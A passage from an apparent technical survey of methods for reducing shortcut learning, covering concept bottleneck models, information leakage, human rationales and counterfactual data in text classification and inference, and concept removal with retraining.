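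Ying and colleagues also used about four million predictions to examine when plausible explanations accompany correct answers. Among the predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation was most plausible, compared with about 12.5% when it was least plausible. Among predictions with unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. This supports the view that plausibility matters only if the explanation is faithful, but the correlation does not show that making explanations more plausible would make answers more accurate.

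VisFIS produced less plausible explanations on average than ordinary training. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between model and human importance scores fell from 0.29 to 0.23, while accuracy under shift rose by seven points. Judging the method by its agreement with people would therefore have meant rejecting it despite the gain in accuracy.

Tests of behaviour on ordinary data were not a good substitute for a test on shifted data either. Ying and colleagues measured whether each model was accurate with only the relevant features, uncertain without them, and stable when irrelevant features changed. Across a large set of models, ordinary accuracy alone correlated at 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding the three measures to the prediction gave 0.85.

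Poor annotations may also have hidden some of the benefit of looking at the right region. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) finds that only 30% of the training questions in its GQA experiments came with all the relevant visual information, because the object detector had missed or misidentified something. No training loss can teach a network to use an object that is missing from its input. More than half of the objects marked as relevant through position matching were also irrelevant to the question.

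### Whether a concept depends on the part it names

A concept predictor can also be accurate for the wrong reason, since it may predict the right tail colour by recognising the species from its head. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this by blacking out parts of an image. If a prediction about the tail depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change it and hiding the head should not.

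On the CUB birds, hiding the part a concept names changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the whole tail was covered. The difference was larger on COCO (0.144 compared with 0.095), a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Filling the hidden area with an average colour instead of black led to similar conclusions.

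Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had seen the same thing in attribution maps, where the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They were unsure whether the fault lay in the model or the maps. Raman and colleagues' test does not use maps, so its result suggests that the fault is more likely in the model.

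Labelling concepts by species is a large part of the problem, because anything that identifies the species then predicts all its concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares labels assigned by species with labels assigned to each photograph, using models that produce a map for each concept. It counts how often the map's peak falls close to the part the concept names. With labels by species, the peak was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the models predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from the head. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The figures for tail and leg concepts remained low, at 8% and 4%.

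Raman and colleagues prove a result that shows how easily this can happen. Suppose $s$ other concepts each have a value that occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images and that predicts the concept in question with an error of at most $\alpha$. A predictor that looks only at those other concepts can then achieve an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s .$$

The second term is the probability that none of the informative values is present, if they occur independently. With ten such concepts, $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is 0.078, so a predictor of tail colour could be right more than 92% of the time without any information from the tail.

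They also searched for the change outside the named part that would alter a concept prediction the most, using generated images with a triangle or square in each position, where one shape can't be predicted from another. Seven-layer networks predicted every concept perfectly, but in the two-shape images a change outside the named part could completely reverse a prediction. Deeper networks were more vulnerable, and neither weight decay nor training against such changes solved the problem without lowering accuracy.

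This is weak evidence of shortcut use, though. When Raman and colleagues simply covered a shape in the same images, the seven-layer network behaved much as it should. Covering the relevant shape changed its predictions by 0.50, and covering an irrelevant one changed them by 0.05. The searched-for changes exploit a weakness that ordinary shifts may never trigger. Concept embedding models were less vulnerable to the search but much worse at telling relevant from irrelevant shapes, with changes of 0.38 and 0.36 respectively.

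Predicting the tail's colour from the head is also a different fault from predicting it from the lake in the background. The head still predicts the tail's colour when only the background changes, so a bottleneck can beat a standard network on TravelingBirds even if its concepts depend on the wrong parts. The bottleneck would fail when familiar parts occur in new combinations, as in a species with the head of one training species and the tail of another. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, training on more of the available combinations of concepts reduced the problem, making predictions for the same concept value more consistent between images.

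### Whether leakage carries the shortcut through

The label predictor in a bottleneck receives numbers that can hold information beyond the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated this with the knee X-rays by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. If only that concept got through, the model could do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value.

With one concept, the joint bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis far better than the predictor given that concept's true value. Its error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80. With all ten concepts its error was 0.42, so the other nine added very little. Independent bottlenecks, whose label predictor learns from the true concepts, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79 with one concept, about as low as the concept's true value allows.

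Sequential bottlenecks can leak too. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that predicted probabilities preserve some of the input's structure, so even uninformative concepts can support accurate labels. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person is male stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". Predictions of "young" can still be accurate, so concept accuracy does not reveal the problem.

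The usual concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept but allows the unit to carry other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) penalizes this extra information by also predicting each unit from its concept. If the value of the "young" unit varies with the team name among people of the same age group, the concept alone cannot predict it, and the loss increases.

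Opinion is divided on how much this has to do with shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task by the condition

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it and $Y$ is the label. The extra information may be legitimate evidence that the concept list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats shortcut learning as a separate problem, which affects neural networks of every kind.

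The distinction is sound, since a model can infer "white neck" from the lake without any leakage. But leakage lets the lake affect the answer in a second way, which concept labels do not supervise. Robustness depends on whether the leaked information still predicts the answer after the shift.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding specks of noise to test images and then replacing the model's concept predictions with the true values. With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model was much less accurate on the noisy images. Since every concept was correct, this loss of accuracy came through the leak.

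Their own model, MixCEM, limits the leak. It represents a concept by a fixed vector $\bar c_i$ plus an image-specific part $r_i(x)$, and scales the latter by the model's confidence:

$$c_i=\bar c_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the predicted probability $\hat p_i$, in bits. At a probability of 0.5 the image-specific part disappears, at 0.9 about half of it remains, and at 0.99 about nine tenths. This reduction suits noisy images, because noise made the concept predictions less certain. The predictions might stay confident when a familiar background appears behind the wrong bird, and information would then still leak through the image-specific part. On TravelingBirds, MixCEM did improve on other models that allow leakage, so the fixed vectors, or the training that makes the model work without the image-specific part, probably help as well.

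### When the concept list is incomplete

Closing the leak lowers accuracy if the concepts leave out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models to recognise 50 kinds of animal with only a tenth of the 85 available concepts. A plain bottleneck was 76.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for a standard network and 90.1% for a concept embedding model. But on noisy images with every concept corrected, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48 percentage points. A designer who does not know which shift to expect has to choose between accuracy on current data and robustness to later shifts, or use a model like MixCEM that is designed to adjust.

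*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes three ways a concept bottleneck can fail after a shift. The concept predictions may change because the images look different. The mix of concepts may change so that the label predictor no longer suits it. The concept list may also be incomplete, in which case there may be no label predictor that works both before and after the shift, so retraining the last step cannot repair the model.

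Leaving out concepts that describe the shortcut can also help. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, retraining without the background concepts helped the nonlinear bottleneck as well as the linear one, improving its worst-group performance by 10.1 and 6.4 points.

An incomplete concept list also makes correcting concepts a less reliable test of whether a model uses them properly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing a wrong concept with the right one can make the answer worse, and that this problem is worse in models with incomplete concept lists. Suppose a bird has a white neck, which adds a point to a species score, and a hooked beak, which subtracts one. If the model misses both, the errors cancel, and correcting only the neck makes the score wrong.

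When a model has a side channel for extra information, correcting its concepts can provably do arbitrarily large harm, even if the channel contains almost everything the concepts omit. Training a model to be accurate with all its concepts corrected reduced the harm from correcting all of them, but did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some. Adding a penalty for each correction that raises the loss worked much better.

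### What masks and concepts have in common

Masks in an attribution loss supervise a heat map, and concept labels supervise a list of predictions. A network can get either of these intermediate results right while relying on a shortcut, a parallel that Dembinsky and colleagues also draw. Concept accuracy therefore deserves the same caution as overlap with a mask, particularly when the test pictures contain the same correlations as the training pictures.

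Mask supervision and concept supervision both depend on data in which the shortcut and the evidence do not always occur together. A program can create such data from masked images by changing the background, provided that the shortcut lies outside the mask. Concept supervision needs photographs that already vary in this way, such as white-necked birds on land as well as on water, and each must be labelled individually.

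The control with wrong annotations would be as useful for concepts as for visual question answering. Koh and colleagues attribute their bottlenecks' advantage on TravelingBirds to concepts that several species share. Someone could test this by giving each species the concept list of another, randomly chosen species and training the same bottleneck. The lists would still overlap between species but no longer describe the birds. If accuracy on the changed backgrounds rose as much as with the true lists, the benefit would come from the sharing and not from what the concepts mean.

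## Human rationales in language tasks

A text classifier can learn to rely on a single word as a shortcut. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) mentions a sentiment classifier that learned to treat "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive film review. In the sentence "The Spielberg romance was enchanting", "Spielberg" and "enchanting" both point to a positive label. An annotator who highlights "enchanting" shows which word should count, but the effect on the model depends on how training uses the highlight.

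### One sentence, several training signals

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the smallest weights $w$ that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a review $x$ with label $y$ (1 for positive, −1 for negative), this constraint is $y\,w\cdot x\ge 1-\xi$, where the slack $\xi$ allows a violation at a price. For each highlighted passage they made a contrast copy $v$ without that passage and added a second constraint:

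$$y\,(w\cdot x-w\cdot v)\;\ge\;\mu\,(1-\xi').$$

Deleting the passage must therefore lower the score for the correct class by at least the margin $\mu$, unless the slack $\xi'$ allows a smaller drop. Training minimises $\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum\xi+C_{\text{contrast}}\sum\xi'$, so a low $C_{\text{contrast}}$ lets the classifier ignore unhelpful highlights.

Suppose the Spielberg sentence is the only training example, and we ignore its three common words. Without the highlight, the smallest weights that reach a score of 1 are 0.5 for "Spielberg" and 0.5 for "enchanting". With $\mu=0.8$, "enchanting" must have a weight of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the name, and with $\mu=1$ the name gets no weight. But the contrast constraint does not act on the name directly, because "Spielberg" is in both copies and cancels out. Its weight falls only because the classifier keeps weights small, and other reviews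 in which the name predicts the label could raise it again.

Later methods supervise the attribution scores of a neural network's input words. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares several losses for this. One of its attribution methods multiplies each input by its gradient, which for the linear classifier gives the weight of each word in the sentence. If the target is 1 for "enchanting" and 0 for the other four words, weights of 0.5 on "enchanting" and 0.5 on "Spielberg" have a mean absolute error of $(0.5+0.5)/5=0.2$. Lowering the weight on "Spielberg" reduces this loss. The "order" loss requires only that no unhighlighted word scores higher than a highlighted one, so it is already zero here and does not change the weight on "Spielberg". Mean absolute error is stricter, but it treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, including any evidence the annotator left out.

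Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, supervise attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different words. A transformer has several sets of these weights, called heads, in each layer. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i\big(a_{hi}-d_i\big)^2,$$

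where $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to word $i$ when it gathers information for the classification, and $d$ divides a total of 1 equally among the highlighted words. A head that splits its attention evenly between "Spielberg" and "enchanting" adds $0.25+0.25=0.5$ to the inner sum. Stacey and colleagues supervise the last attention layer, where the vector for "enchanting" has already absorbed information from the words around it. A head could attend only to "enchanting" and still pick up the name.

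Another approach selects words before classifying. One network, the selector, selects which words of the sentence to keep, and a second network classifies from those words alone. If the selector keeps only "enchanting", the classifier never receives "Spielberg". Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, train both networks together on the label loss plus a loss for every word on which the selector's choice differs from the annotator's.

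A model can also be trained to explain its label in writing. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained text generators to produce a label followed by an explanation, for example "positive" and then "because the romance was enchanting". The training objective rewards the model for predicting each word of this output but does not penalise it for using "Spielberg" to arrive at "positive".

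Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe a different use of written reasons, in which a parser turns the explanation into a rule. For example, "positive because it calls the romance enchanting" might become a rule that labels any review containing "enchanting romance" as positive. Applying the rule to unlabelled reviews produces extra training examples with somewhat unreliable labels.

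Finally, the annotator can edit the sentence instead of explaining it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to reverse a text's label by changing as little of the text as possible. "The Spielberg romance was tedious" would be a negative counterpart to the original sentence. The smallest weights that classify both sentences correctly are 1 for "enchanting", −1 for "tedious" and 0 for "Spielberg". Ordinary training on the labels is enough to find these weights, because "Spielberg" now occurs equally often with each label.

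### Highlighted words on new data

Zaidan and colleagues' contrast constraint raised accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 training reviews. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection, so this is evidence that highlights help a model learn, but not that they reduce its reliance on shortcuts. The highlights are also imperfect as masks. A model trained only on the highlighted phrases was less accurate than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed, so the unmarked text contained plenty of usable evidence. Annotators also sometimes marked the same passage in support of opposite labels, as with a sentence that began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

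Joshi and colleagues did test on other datasets. They trained a transformer on short film reviews and tested it on reviews of products, restaurants and films. They also studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For this task, they trained on e-SNLI, which adds annotators' explanations of the labels to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They tested on MNLI, which draws on more varied kinds of text. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for inference, averaged over three runs. All the losses in it use mean absolute error.

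| Training | Short film reviews (as in training) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (as in training) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Highlights, input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Highlights, attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Highlights, learned attribution | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
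| Word lists, input times gradient | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | – | – |

The first two kinds of supervision hardly changed accuracy on familiar film reviews but improved it on every new dataset. Some of these gains are uncertain because the results for labels alone varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on long film reviews and 4.4 on MNLI. The comparison also did not test random highlights, so some of the benefit could come from the extra loss term rather than from what people marked.

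The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. There, Joshi and colleagues ignored the individual annotations and marked every word that appears in a general dictionary of emotional words. This did about as well as highlights made for each review. The model may therefore have needed only the general hint that sentiment words matter, which doesn't require annotating each example. Word lists did worse on short artificial sentences designed to test particular skills, where only one of the supervised versions beat training on labels alone.

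Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, which group a test example with versions that people have edited to change the right answer. A model passes a group only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. On film reviews, the share of groups passed rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with the input-times-gradient loss. On inference, accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but the model got little better at responding to the edits, as the share of groups passed rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

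#### Attention and its shuffled control

Stacey and colleagues' experiment on inference is the more careful one. They trained BERT, an early transformer, on all 550,000 SNLI pairs with 25 random seeds. They also included a control missing from *ER-Test*, in which they shuffled the attention targets among the words of the premise and, separately, those of the hypothesis.

| Test | Labels only | Attention supervised | Shuffled targets |
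|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong) | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI, average of two sets | 72.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| HANS (pairs on which simple rules of word overlap fail) | 56.8% | 58.4% | – |
| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to defeat models) | 31.8% | 31.4% | – |

Shuffled targets did worse than no supervision, so the content of the annotations matters here, unlike in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments on visual questions. Supervised models' greater attention to the premise also doesn't explain the gain by itself, although it could have weakened a shortcut through the hypothesis. Shuffling kept the total target attention on each sentence the same, and the shuffled targets brought no gain.

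The gains are small, though, and accuracy on HANS is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Joshi and colleagues reported larger gains on inference, but they started from a much weaker model. It reached an F1 of 76 on familiar pairs, while Stacey and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 90%. Attention supervision improved the SNLI accuracy of DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, by only 0.1 points.

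An example from Stacey and colleagues suggests why highlights do so little for this task. The premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator explained that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, and from this explanation their procedure marks "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". But Ross, Peters and Marasović list "sleeping" among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the SNLI training data. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it reads "sleeping" is taking a shortcut, and the highlight directs its attention to that same word. The true evidence is the relation between "sleeping" and "swims", which a list of relevant words cannot express. The shortcut is part of the evidence here, as with the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans, whereas "Spielberg" can be separated from "enchanting", which fits the larger gains on reviews.

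Reducing the annotator's full sentence to a list of words loses the relation it states. Hartmann and Sonntag note that Stacey and colleagues got similar results from free-text explanations and from highlights, and suggest that this is because the annotators were encouraged to use the highlighted words in their explanations. They found almost no other studies that compare types of explanation or ways of using them.

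### Selecting words, and the shortcuts selection creates

A selector that hides irrelevant words from the classifier seems to offer a stronger guarantee than an attribution loss. Carton and colleagues first checked how much a perfect selection could improve the classifier. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, an ordinary BERT model had an accuracy of 68% with the whole passage and 74% with only the sentences that people had highlighted.

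A trained selector did not produce that gain. Its selections matched the human highlights only moderately (an F1 of 46.5), and the classifier's accuracy was 67.0%, slightly below the 68.1% of a model without a selector. The selector lowered accuracy on e-SNLI from 89.7% to 87.8%, but raised it from 90.2% to 90.7% on FEVER, a task of checking claims against Wikipedia.

When Carton and colleagues removed about 40% of the words from the human highlights on MultiRC, the advantage over using the whole passage disappeared. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. They therefore tried penalising the selector more heavily for missed words and having it select whole sentences. They also tried telling the classifier which words the selector had chosen without hiding the rest. The best combinations reached 71.2% on MultiRC, 91.5% on FEVER and 90.1% on e-SNLI, although the e-SNLI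 gain over plain BERT was not statistically significant.

These three best models all mark the selected words but leave the others visible, so the classifier can still use a shortcut among the unselected words. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. They measured accuracy on ordinary test data, where access to a shortcut can only help, so their results favour the version that would protect least against a distribution shift.

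Hiding the unselected words has a weakness of its own, which Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe. The selector reads the whole text and can pass on what it has learned through its choice of words. Suppose "was" and "the" are equally common in positive and negative reviews. A selector could keep "was" from the positive reviews and "the" from the negative ones. The classifier would then find that "was" always means "positive", although the word says nothing about the label in the original data. In symbols, a pattern $t$ with $P(y\mid t)=P(y)$ in the data can have

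$$P(y\mid t,g)\neq P(y)$$

after the selector $g$ has chosen what to show. In one of their examples, the selector reduced a positive beer review to a single full stop, and the classifier still answered "positive".

The selection can therefore create a spurious correlation in data that had none. The same mechanism could hide an existing shortcut. A selector might detect "Spielberg" but pass "was" to the classifier instead. The classifier's answer would then depend on a name it never received.

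Liu and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that this happens in practice. In the first experiment, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, without using the labels. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. This is weaker support than it seems, because nothing in the selector's training would lead it to encode the labels. The first classifier also did poorly on new reviews, so it had probably memorised its training fragments.

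Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained an "attacker" to select words from a review that would make the classifier give the wrong answer. It succeeded very often against the standard system, which suggests that the classifier was responding to patterns with little meaning. They then trained the classifier to be uncertain about whatever the attacker selected, much as Ying and colleagues trained image models to be uncertain without the foreground. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. Across nine settings on beer reviews, the selected words also agreed better with human highlights, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1. But this agreement measures plausibility, and the experiments do not show how much the training helps when the data shift.

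These selectors learned without human highlights. Supervising them should limit private signals, since a selector that must keep "enchanting" cannot simply substitute "was". The moderate agreement that Carton and colleagues achieved on MultiRC suggests that supervised selectors would still have considerable freedom to use such signals.

### Writing reasons with the answer

Written reasons can express relations that highlights cannot, so they might help more on inference. Ross, Peters and Marasović tested this with six models of 140 to 774 million parameters from three families (T5, BART and GPT-2). They trained each model with and without human-written reasons on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs. They also used multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

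To measure reliance on shortcuts, they looked for words that appeared with a label in the training data more often than expected by chance. They then split the ordinary test set into an easy part, where following these associations gives the right answer, and a hard part, where it gives the wrong one. They also tested on HANS and on sentence pairs that people had edited to change the label.

The table shows results for the larger BART model trained on 1,000 pairs, averaged over five runs. In the control, each training example came with a reason written for a different example.

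| Test | Labels only | Change with true reasons | Change with shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

True reasons helped on most tests and shuffled ones hurt, so regularisation alone does not explain the benefit. The exception was HANS, where the model performed at about chance and shuffled reasons did at least as well as true ones.

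With larger training sets, however, training on reasons lowered accuracy on the hard part of SNLI and on the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, for every model except the larger BART. It also made the T5 models worse on HANS at every training set size. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more from reasons or lost less. Results on the common-sense questions were more mixed, and most improvements on the hard part were within the statistical error.

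The kind of reason also mattered. On the hard part of the common-sense questions, the larger BART model gained 2.2 points from 1,000 reasons why the right answer was right. It lost 3.7 points with reasons why the other answers were wrong, and 1.7 with reasons that combined the two. Cutting the longer reasons to the same maximum length did not remove the harm. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that reasons may help if they are about the right answer's topic. Their result makes it doubtful that a model would benefit from a sentence such as "the director's name is irrelevant", although the reasons tested ruled out wrong answers, not wrong evidence.

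Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, reach a more favourable conclusion from training data with planted cues. The two results need not conflict. A planted cue has no connection with the task, so a human rationale will never mention it, whereas SNLI's shortcuts include words such as "sleeping" that good rationales often contain. Learning to write about "sleeping" whenever the label is "contradiction" gives a model more training on that association.

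#### Larger models and reasoning steps

All these inference models are small by current standards. The trend within model families suggests that larger models could benefit more, but the trend with training data suggests the opposite, and neither can be confidently extrapolated to models a thousand times larger. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still finds mixed effects from training language models on rationales. The training sometimes worsened performance and sometimes made models more reliable than those trained without rationales. Gains in performance and reliability went together, and both depended on task difficulty. These results are a reason not to assume that written rationales help by default, but a general gain in reliability does not show whether a model has stopped using a particular shortcut.

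Whether a reason can be faithful depends partly on whether it comes before or after the label. Ross, Peters and Marasović's models generated the label first, because earlier work had found this order more accurate after fine-tuning, so the written reason could not influence the label. Training on reasons can change the label only by changing the network's shared parameters, as in multitask training on concepts without a bottleneck.

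Current models often write out reasoning steps before they answer, so the steps can affect the answer. But the steps are not a bottleneck, because the model has access to the original text throughout. It might predict "positive" from the word "Spielberg", write that the romance was enchanting, and then give an answer that agrees with what it wrote.

Behavioural tests can distinguish the two cases. If replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown name changes the answer but the written reason never mentions the director, the reason omits something that influenced the answer. One could also keep the review unchanged and rewrite the reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Neither check replaces testing on shifted data, because the written steps may rely on the shortcut.

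### Editing the text instead

Counterfactual editing uses the annotator's knowledge without asking for an explanation. For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues had people revise either the premise or the hypothesis so that the label changed. For example, the label for the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed" changes from contradiction to entailment when the premise is revised to describe a dog asleep in its bed. "Sleeping" then occurs with both labels, so the model has to compare the sentences. This solves the problem that highlights could not, because it breaks the link between the word and the label without requiring annotators to mark the word as relevant or irrelevant.

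The table gives accuracy for one model trained on different sets of pairs.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Test pairs with revised premises | Test pairs with revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300, original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Replacing some original pairs with revised ones, while keeping the training set at 8,300 pairs, raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on the original pairs. A model trained on 60 times as many pairs, all original, was still 10 points less accurate on revised premises than the model trained on the mixed set. A shortcut based on the hypothesis does the most harm on this test because the hypothesis stays the same while the answer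 changes. On revised hypotheses, however, the larger set of original pairs led to higher accuracy than the mixed set.

Kaushik and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly by training a different network on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69% when trained on the original data and 44% when trained on the original and revised data together. Adding the revised data had removed most of the clues to the label in the hypotheses.

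The gains on revised test pairs may be partly due to familiarity, since people made these pairs in the same way as the revised training pairs. Across Ross, Peters and Marasović's models, the changes in accuracy on edited pairs and on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27. Improvement against one set of shortcuts is therefore a weak predictor of improvement against another, which is a reason to try several shifted tests.

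#### Automatic edits

A program can make some of these edits. In Wang and Culotta's work on film and book reviews, classifiers trained on the original texts lost 10 to 37 points of accuracy on versions that people had edited. In the book reviews, for instance, "free" was a sign of a negative review because of sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me".

The method finds words that determine the label by looking for pairs of nearly identical contexts with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". It then replaces each such word with its opposite and reverses the label. For example, a negative text about a free book that sounds boring gets a positive copy in which the free book sounds interesting, so "free" becomes less informative about the label. Adding these texts to the training data raised accuracy on the human-edited tests by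 12 to 25 points.

When people supplied the important words instead, about 50 words were enough to match training on 1,700 hand-edited reviews. Together with Joshi and colleagues' result for word lists, this suggests that much of the human knowledge needed to classify sentiment fits into a short list that applies to every review. Such a list is unlikely to work as well for inference, where no fixed set of words determines the answer.

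Replacing single words also produces rather uniform text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes that read more naturally. Training on the edited text improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) trains BERT without edits or reasons, in two stages. The first stage encourages the last-layer features to be independent of one another. The second retrains only the final classifier, favouring features whose removal would change a correct answer and giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong. On four text datasets, two of them with shortcuts added, the method did better on most tasks than the alternatives that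 use no group labels. In some cases it also beat methods that use group labels on all the training data.

As with images, such reweighting works only if the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut. If every review that mentions Spielberg is positive, there are no exceptions, but adding a single edited sentence such as "The Spielberg romance was tedious" creates one.

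## Correcting a trained model through its concepts and internal features

A list of about 50 sentiment words can correct a review classifier because each word means much the same in every review. Named concepts similarly reduce the work of correction, because a person can decide once that "lake" is irrelevant to a bird's species and apply that decision to every photograph.

Researchers usually start from a trained model and find the concepts or internal features that drive its predictions. A person or a language model then judges which are irrelevant. A program removes or penalises those, and retrains the rest of the model where needed.

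### Removing concepts from a bottleneck

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested these steps on two bottleneck models that need no concept labels. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each a group of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches phrases such as "hooked seabird beak", and relies on 10 to 30 of them. Six computer science graduate students marked the patches and phrases that seemed irrelevant. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

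| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug retraining | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Adding an intercept of −1 to the two-feature waterbird model shows how removal can hurt. The score is then $z=x_1+2x_2-1$, and the waterbird with $x_1=0.2$ scores 1.2 over water. Deleting the water feature leaves $z=x_1-1$, so the same bird scores −0.8 and is classified as a landbird. The remaining weight and the intercept suited a model that could use the water feature, and retraining can adjust them.

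Deleting the background concepts, as described earlier, left the nonlinear bottleneck in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* recognising only 11.7% of waterbirds over land. A linear bottleneck fell to 50% overall accuracy, which the paper attributes to a lack of remaining evidence. Its group accuracies do not fit that explanation. A model without evidence would give every picture the same answer, scoring 100% on both groups of one class and 0% on both groups of the other. The paper instead lists 100% for the two groups in their usual habitat and 0% for the other two, as if the model classified by background alone, so two entries may be in the wrong columns.

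Retraining on bird concepts alone avoided this collapse and raised accuracy on the mismatched groups by 6.4 to 13.3 points. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was still only 35.2% with the linear model and 41.3% with the nonlinear one.

In another of the paper's experiments, models learned to recognise beds from photographs, most of which included cats, and were then tested on beds with dogs. Deleting the "cat" concept without retraining lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. The nonlinear model's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%, so the harm depends on how much a model relies on the deleted concept.

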